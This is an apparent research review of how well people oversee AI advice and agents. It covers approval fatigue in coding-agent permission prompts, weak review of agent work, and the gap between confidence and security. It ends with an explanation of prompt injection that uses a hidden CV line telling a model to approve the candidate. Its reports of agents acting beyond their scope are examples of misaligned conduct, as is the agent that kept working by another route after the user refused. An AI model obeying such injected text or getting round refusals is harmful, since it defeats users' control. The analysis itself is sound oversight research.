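### Experts also ignore good advice

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI advice cut accuracy by 7.1 points in a professional dermatology task and by 17.2 points among non-experts judging art. In the art task, people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them had probably stopped considering the advice. Resistance alone is a poor measure of judgement, because people can resist bad advice by ignoring all advice.

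The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians with access to GPT-5.4. The physicians wrote somewhat better treatment plans with AI than without, but often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. Adding all the model's suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved.

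Accepting every AI recommendation is still unsafe. Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems alone and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. It is harder for a physician to notice that an otherwise sensible plan lacks a necessary test than to spot a wrong drug.

There is less evidence from real clinics, since most of these studies use written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence on whether they accepted occasional errors, because a few diagnoses changed by wrong advice would barely alter the overall pattern of the notes.

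### From single cases to streams of actions

A security analyst reading an AI system's verdict on a suspicious login is in much the same position as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis. The system may call the login harmless and cite log entries from the right account and hour that don't show it was. Such entries seem likely to make the analyst less wary, as the citations did with the physicians, although none of these trials tested security staff. The findings on experience probably apply to security work too, which matters if a company leaves the night shift to junior staff and an AI assistant.

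Missing feedback may be a bigger problem in security than in medicine, because an analyst who closes an alert on an AI's advice may never learn that the alert was a real intrusion. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied more on better advisers only when they learned the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

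These percentages do not carry over to people supervising AI agents. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial had planted errors, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong. Someone supervising an agent may see hundreds of correct actions before a harmful one, and people watch less carefully when failures are rare. The physicians in Chanda's study also had to commit to their own answer before they saw CORA's. A person watching an agent change firewall rules usually has no answer of their own to defend, and may get no signal of when to form one.

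Short trials also miss how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this change. They split the aid's total effect at any given decision into the immediate effect it would have on a first-time user and the habituation effect that comes from earlier use.

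Suppose an aid raises an analyst's accuracy by 8 points on the first day. After 500 alerts she checks its advice less, and her accuracy is 10 points lower than that of a colleague who has just started using it. The total effect is now 8 − 10 = −2 points, so she would do better without the aid. A trial with six cases would have measured an effect close to 8 points.

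## How well do people check what AI agents ask permission to do?

People approve many of the harmful or unwanted actions that agents propose. They do worst with long streams of technical requests, and better when requests are few and in plain language.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands (typed instructions to the computer). In manual mode, it shows an approval prompt before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in an ordinary approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the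 tester approved the command, which never ran.

Testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which the company offers in place of the prompts, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The results break down like this:

| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
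| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed whatever the automated check let through, they would have caught six more commands, and the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to spot. Testers stopped 5% of them, compared with 15% of those the check caught.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

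The testers had nothing of their own at stake and could reasonably think that a destructive command in a throwaway environment does no harm, so 13.6% may understate how carefully programmers guard their own company's database. But programmers at work meet dangerous commands much less often than once a session, which makes each one easier to miss. They also have deadlines, and nobody is evaluating how they answer the prompts. The figure for everyday work could be higher or lower.

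The company was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Small flaws in the design can't explain a margin of 800 to 6. But that margin covers only clearly dangerous commands, and a full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each side blocked.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, described the automated check as no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That advice is sound if people review such changes much more carefully than most of the testers did.

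### What programmers approve in their own work

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request they see. The earlier article reported that they accept 93% of prompts, and the August announcement reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous prompt and no others will approve 99.9% of all prompts. Users who reject 3% of prompts may be refusing some harmless actions that they don't want.

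Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and users can easily form an opinion about it. The rejections show that people will refuse an agent when they are engaged with the question. The rate doesn't measure how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, since people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

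Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every Python script lets an agent use a script to delete files, send data out or start other programs without a prompt, even though the rule looks narrower than switching the checks off.

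Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

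These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If two equally large groups each had 63 harmful sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 sessions in the manual group and 2,625 in the automated group, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept the prompts may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that the user's own rules allowed without a prompt. The comparison favours the automated check, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

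### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Someone who stops approving each action may still be supervising the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

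The company thinks experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it resembles how a good manager treats a capable employee.

However, most of these interruptions seem to be about getting the work done, not about danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage. Experienced users also let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and a single turn can include many actions. The trend may partly reflect who keeps using the tool, since people who distrust it are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. The data don't show whether these users would have stopped the planted command more often than the paid testers did.

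### Why programmers click through

Checking every permission prompt takes a regular user a lot of time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and the August announcement refers to dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 10 seconds each, 200 prompts would take about 33 minutes, or roughly a seventh of a four-hour day with the agent.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

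Respondents probably check less carefully than they said, because people tend to overestimate their own diligence and may not notice their attention fading. They were also recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views on the subject.

Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. That helps only if they can tell from the prompt what the action will do.

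People often can't check what AI agents ask permission to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few cases involved both. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so a programmer who intends to examine every deletion would miss one inside the script.

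A person who refuses an agent's request may block only one command when they meant to rule out a whole approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while using an agent to find a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

Approval prompts are only one way to supervise an agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it live and review the results afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But 40.2% said they let agents run with little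 active monitoring.

### Fewer prompts in plain language

People outside the software industry did much better in an experiment with short, clear prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions, including inbox tasks and a trip to the airport. The user's stated goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or publicly announcing that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in everyday words and gave the recipient, data or amount involved.

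One group of 34 participants approved or denied all 18 actions, spending about eight seconds on each. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and approved 94.1% of the required ones. Their most common lapse was approving a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed the call, though many people would not mind it. Excluding that call, they blocked about two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

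The difference between 59.6% and the paid testers' 13.6% could come from the plain wording, the length of the 18-prompt session, or how often something was wrong. Seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so participants probably had far more practice at saying no than the owner of a real assistant would get.

Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. For a second group, a model let eight of the actions through automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. (Automated review has gaps of its own, and Yan cites a test in which it missed some deliberately ambiguous cases.)

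A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. All three groups rated their control about equally high.

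The third group's result is surprising and needs replication. Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group. People may have felt that they had already done part of the checking by writing a rule, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

### Watching an agent at work

Some agents operate websites for a person, who can watch and step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well this works on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent through another eight by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

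Participants did better when supervising the agent than when working alone on ten of the 16 dark patterns, the same on four and worse on two. With pre-ticked settings, for example, they avoided the trap 33.3% of the time alone and 80% of the time when supervising. When the agent explicitly asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it. Like the 39% rejection rate for plans, this suggests that people do check an occasional request about something that obviously matters.

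Part of the improvement came from participants giving up on a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Giving up has no consequences in an experiment, but someone who needs the purchase may carry on. The agent also contributed to the improvement, as it had performed best in an earlier round and stopped to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps.

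When an agent helped them, participants focused more narrowly, looking mainly at the item it had chosen or the tab it had opened and overlooking manipulation elsewhere on the site. They failed to notice a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Eight participants said they switched between reading the agent's plan and watching its actions, and often missed what it did because the screen changed so quickly.

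*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The method more reliably affected how many problematic actions participants encountered than how well they corrected them. When people agreed on a plan with the agent, it tended to take fewer problematic actions, but people did not improve as much at stopping the ones that still occurred. Whether someone stepped in also depended on whether the risky moment looked like it called for a decision. This may explain much of the gap between the studies, since placing an order is easier to recognize as a decision than a dangerous command between two harmless ones.

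### Why review gets harder as tasks get longer

Agents can now take on much longer jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this figure for each generation of models, and it was about an hour in March 2025. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

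If a person spends 10 seconds checking each step, a 20-step task takes about three minutes to check and a 400-step task takes more than an hour. The person also has to stay at the screen, or come back to it, whenever the agent needs an answer. If their chance of stopping a dangerous step is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's experiment, they will stop 17% of the dangerous steps in the short task but only about 6.5% in the long one.

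A longer task also gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99.5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 20 steps and 87% over 400. To judge step 300, the reviewer may have to know what the agent found or changed at step 40. This is even harder when helper agents work at the same time. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues said it was impossible to follow what the helper agents were doing.

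According to *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), confirming every step of an agent's work is tedious, but if people check only the finished work, a single early error can spread through everything that follows and force them to start again. The paper proposes scheduling confirmations at chosen points during the task.

People also miss errors in finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave a web agent several jobs at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated the youth ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants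 noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The agent had recorded its steps, but participants found the record long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. In the second study, people who saw a flowchart summarizing the agent's process identified only 39% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% for people who saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough.

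In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface. Participants took slightly less time with it, and their accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9% with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones, and the new interface made them more confident when they did.

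The pressure on reviewers may grow more slowly than METR's figures suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that the tasks agents complete in real work at OpenAI are getting longer much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds, though the longest turns, about one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Anthropic.

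People supervise AI agents less closely on complex tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of the actions that agents took through its developer service on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks. This is probably partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

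Only a small share of actions may need a person's full attention. In a sample of nearly a million actions from the same service, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 400-step task would include about three irreversible steps, few enough for someone to read each one properly. But a model classified the actions individually, and a single action may not show, for example, whether a deleted folder has a backup.

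## How far apart are the security people feel and the security they have?

The two can be very far apart, and for a single safeguard it is possible to put a number on the distance. Ask the people who rely on the safeguard what share of dangerous actions they think it stops, then test it and subtract the share it really stops. A team that believes its approval step catches 90% of dangerous actions, when a test puts the figure at 13.6%, has a gap of 76.4 percentage points. (The 13.6% is what paid testers managed in Anthropic's experiment.)

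### What a false belief costs

Suppose the team's agent proposes ten dangerous actions a year. The team expects one to get through, but about 8.6 do. In general, if an agent proposes N dangerous actions, and a safeguard stops a share m of them when people believe it stops a share b, then N × (b − m) more harmful actions happen than people expected. Here that is 10 × (0.9 − 0.136), or about 7.6 a year.

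The team will also use its 90% figure to decide what else the agent may do. Suppose each harmful action costs $20,000 on average, and the team is considering connecting the agent to two more systems. This would save $100,000 a year in staff time but triple the number of dangerous actions.

| | Review stops 90% (believed) | Review stops 13.6% (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a year now | 1 | 8.6 |
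| Harmful actions a year with wider access | 3 | 25.9 |
| Yearly loss now | $20,000 | $172,800 |
| Yearly loss with wider access | $60,000 | $518,400 |

The team estimates that wider access will add $40,000 in losses and save $100,000, so it approves the change. At the measured rate, wider access would add $345,600 in losses. The team's reasoning is sound, but it assumed the wrong rate.

The same number makes a second safeguard look like poor value. A tool that costs $30,000 a year and stops half of what the reviewers miss would seem to save only $10,000 at the present level of access, but it would really save $86,400.

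A team can roughly estimate what share of dangerous requests its reviewers stop without much work, by planting harmless imitations among the real requests. If reviewers really stop 90%, the chance that they stop five or fewer out of ten is about one in 600, so ten planted requests are enough to expose an error that large. Telling 90% from 80% would take closer to a hundred. The test will probably overstate how well reviewers do, because those who know about it may look harder for a while and planted requests come up more often than real dangerous ones.

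### Programmers who were sure of faulty code

People can also be wrong about a particular piece of work they have just checked. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious failure for another, and code with a hidden defect for the third. The programmers could hand in their work only after it passed a set of automatic checks, which caught the obvious failures but not the hidden defects. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

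The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results (39%). After 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost no help in telling who had caught the defect. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. These ratings are not probabilities, so the study can't give the gap between confidence and performance in percentage points.

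Confidence did not follow task difficulty either. In one task, a hidden defect caused a gym-style timetable to merge back-to-back classes into one. Only one of 12 programmers fixed it, and average confidence was 4.08. In another, which totaled each member's charges, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Nine of 12 fixed that defect, and average confidence was 4.50.

In 65 of the 71 cases, programmers did more than the required automatic checks. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. Rerunning the example could not reveal the refund error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. In 35 cases, programmers ran a test or asked a question that revealed evidence of the defect, though in five of those they did not understand what the evidence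 meant.

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were better signs than confidence of whether a programmer had caught the defect. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code after finding the problem. They also rated how thoroughly they had checked. Among the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other, this rating averaged 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. A manager might therefore learn more by asking "did you check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "are you sure?"

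Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### What a visible failure does to attention

After the first round, the programmers saw how their three solutions had performed. In the second round they fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, while their average confidence barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks tested something the task required. That is fairly encouraging, although one participant said the results made them suspect a trap, and few people at work are given scored results after three tasks.

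An obvious failure also seemed to make programmers more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this holds up, a single success was enough to end the added alertness, and in everyday use nearly every failure is followed by a success.

The samples are too small to rely on. The 11 cases came from six people, and if those people had fixed three more defects, the rates would have been 36% and 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. Different tasks also appeared in different positions, though the gap in rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Across all the hidden defects, the rate was about the same for those that came before a visible failure (39%) and those that came after one (40%).

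The study has other limits. The researchers planted the defects, the tasks were short, and the programmers had no stake in the software. Some said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. Limited checking could explain why they missed defects, but not why they were so sure there weren't any.

### Insecure code that people believed was secure

Researchers saw something similar before coding agents existed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, a Stanford University study, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and 14 worked without it. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks that counted. In one task, 36% of that group, compared with 7% of the others, wrote a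 program open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than people who wrote secure ones. On a task about restricting access to files, the average trust rating was 4.0 out of 5 for people with insecure answers and 1.5 for people with secure ones.

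The comparison group had 14 people, so 7% is one person. When the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect on security fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Codex is also several generations old.

Later findings on the code's security are more mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 58 students in which an assistant raised the rate of critical security bugs by less than 10%, and another study in which an assistant improved security only on complex problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional developers each did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and a different task without it. No program was fully secure in either condition, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. The standard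 was strict, since a program had to include every recommended protection, but some of the omissions were basic, such as not checking a server's identity.

The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet few realised their code fell short. They said their code was lacking after eight of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and three of the 44 done with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence about security was therefore common even without AI.

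Copilot may still have added to the danger indirectly. On the harder task, which involved getting permission to read a user's Gmail account, 10 of 22 developers produced a working program without Copilot and 20 of 22 did with it. Insecure code that doesn't run is unlikely to reach customers, so an assistant that doubles the number of working programs without making them safer puts more insecure software into use. The people who release it feel about as sure of it as they did before.

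When the researchers told Copilot to review the code against security best practice, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, but only 42% of the missing server checks, and it never mentioned several of the flaws in the Gmail task. Such a review makes the code a little safer, but a developer who reads that the assistant has done one will probably feel much safer. The Copilot version in the study ran on GPT-4o, and current models may well do better.

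In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, short statements that test whether a program's result is right. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged about 74% of the correct assertions accurately and 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Confidence rose from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25 when a poor explanation accompanied the assertion.

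### Wanting an agent to manage everything

Outside programming, people are drawn to agents that would protect them by having access to all their accounts. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their privacy, then showed 116 people in the United States storyboards of nine imaginary privacy agents. The three favourites all dealt with information people had already shared. One would find a user's public details and suggest how to anonymise them. The other two would work without supervision. One would adjust old material as the user's preferences changed, and the other would delete past inputs at intervals the user had set. The ideas that only gave users information or advice mostly ranked lower.

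Participants expected the agents to be more accurate than themselves, and some looked forward to "peace of mind". Several implied that the agent should have broad access so that it could manage "everything". But one participant pointed out that if the app were hacked, all the important data would be in one place, and another thought a fully autonomous agent for social media posts would have too much power.

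These people were reacting to drawings, so the study measures their hopes and is weak evidence of how they would behave with a real agent and its list of permissions. Still, the agent in the drawings would make users feel they had more privacy from the first day. How much privacy they actually had would depend on how well the agent judges what is sensitive, which Xu and Li doubt current models can do reliably, and on whether anyone else can get control of the agent.

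In another 2026 study, *Are You Sure?*, about 75% of users felt sure they could notice problems with AI, but they noticed only 7.3% of attacks in the task they rated riskiest.

### What organisations say about their controls

Several surveys from 2026 compare organisations' confidence with their controls or incidents. The best documented is from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, which surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. In that survey, 68% reported high confidence that they could see their AI agents, but 82% had discovered in the past year an agent they didn't know about.

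Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It found that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access, meaning only the permissions a task requires (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes another survey, of 1,100 decision-makers, in which 84% claimed to see how AI systems reach their data, while 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

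The overlap between the two answers matters more than either percentage. If 68% of respondents are confident and 82% found unknown agents, then at least 68 + 82 − 100 = 50% are in both groups.

| Survey | Confident | Compared with | Smallest share confident in spite of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% | 82% found unknown agents | 50% |
| Lagonsin (Cequence survey) | 94% | 33% enforce least privilege | 61% |
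| Help Net Security | 84% | 49% can audit every action | 35% |

None of the three surveys measures the gap reliably, because nobody tested the security controls. The surveys only compare people's answers to different questions, and those answers may not conflict. An organisation may find an unknown agent because its monitoring has improved, which would give it some reason to feel confident afterwards. Seeing how AI systems reach data is a weaker claim than auditing every action, so an organisation could do the first without the second. The sponsors also sell products that address the problem. Token Security, whose product discovers and controls AI agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questions.

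The least-privilege comparison is the most informative because the question and the control concern the same thing. An organisation that grants broad standing permissions has little basis for believing that its agents have only the access they need. It might have been lucky, or its agents might need broad access, but neither seems likely for 61% of large firms.

Incidents are harder to interpret. In the Cequence survey, 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, but more than half of those had stopped it before it did damage, which could mean that the controls worked. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* reports on a survey in which more than four in five organisations were confident they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, and up to 72% of the confident ones had suffered such an incident in the past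 year. Without the rate among the other organisations, it's hard to tell whether confidence indicated better security. If 95% of them had suffered an incident, for example, confidence would be a fairly good sign of it.

Organisations are meanwhile giving AI more access. Help Net Security reports that 70% of organisations let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Raghu Nandakumara, of the security company Illumio, told the site that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

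### What keeps the gap hidden

A team whose review stops only 13.6% of dangerous actions may not notice how poor the review is, because many dangerous actions do no visible harm. A command that exposes a database to the internet is dangerous even if no outsider finds it. Suppose the team reviews ten dangerous proposals a year, and each one that gets through has a one in ten chance of causing damage that somebody notices. The team has about a 41% chance of a year with no visible damage. If its review stopped 90% of dangerous actions, the chance would be about 90%. A clean year is therefore only about twice as likely with a good review as with a very poor one, but the team will probably take it as proof that its review works.

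The number of refusals is also misleading, because worse reviewers refuse fewer dangerous actions and so make the agent look safer. Reviewers who stop 13.6% of ten dangerous actions a year refuse about 1.4. If the team believes they stop 90%, it will conclude that the agent proposed only 1.5 dangerous actions and that almost none got through.

Tidy output also adds to people's sense of security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, reports that AI coding assistants produce plausible, working code but leave out security measures unless someone asks for them. Nothing on the screen shows that a protection is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. One participant in *Looks Fine to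 Me* said that passing the automatic checks meant the code was correct, even though the instructions had warned that the checks were incomplete.

*The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) proposes a more general mechanism, in which people take an AI's interpretation of something, such as a suspicious message, as a sign of safety and lower their guard. The paper outlines experiments to test this but has no results yet.

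An agent that uses its own permissions for the wrong purpose leaves log entries that look like ordinary work, so logs don't correct a false sense of security. Many logs also record an approval the same way whether the person studied the request for two minutes or clicked in half a second, so an organisation can mistake 10,000 approvals for 10,000 reviews. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 38% of respondents said that an action beyond an agent's scope requires human approval, a control that depends on how carefully the approver reviews the request. Only 11% said they block such actions automatically.

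Counting activity has the same weakness even when people do more than click. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers did more checks than required on 92% of the tasks with hidden defects, but they fixed 39% of the defects.

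## How does giving an AI system access open new ways in for attackers?

An attacker who wants a company's contracts has usually had to break into its network or steal an employee's password. If the company has given an AI agent access to the contracts, the attacker may only need to put a message where the agent will read it. Jennifer Ewbank, formerly the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, makes this point in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. Attackers can also steal the credentials an agent uses, tamper with its tools, or feed false information to one agent so that others act on it.

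### Why a language model can take data for instructions

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter's software that passes each CV to a language model, with an instruction to score it against the job's requirements. One candidate adds a line of hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The candidate can't log in to the recruiter's system, but the hidden line reaches the model in the same block of text as the recruiter's instruction, and the model may act on it.

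This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form, but programmers know how to prevent SQL injection. They send the database a command with a placeholder and supply the visitor's entry separately, so the database treats the entry as a value to look up or store, whatever it contains. This works because executing a command and handling a value are different operations inside the database.

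A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens so far. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both part of that sequence. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, and can train the model to give the recruiter's instruction priority, which both make the model less likely to follow the hidden line. But the marks are just more text in the sequence, and the training changes the odds of each next token without creating a separate channel for commands. David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He also warns against relying on filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording them.

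People also receive instructions and information through the same channel. A human recruiter who found the hidden line would ignore it, because she knows that candidates don't decide who gets an interview. A model can learn to do much the same, and the newest ones do it well. But it can't offer the database's guarantee, because protection depends on the model judging each case correctly, and an attacker can keep looking for one it gets wrong.

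The harm an attacker can cause depends on what the model can do. If it only scores CVs, the worst result is a wasted interview. If it can use tools, David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct use of those tools.

### EchoLeak and a later flaw in the same product

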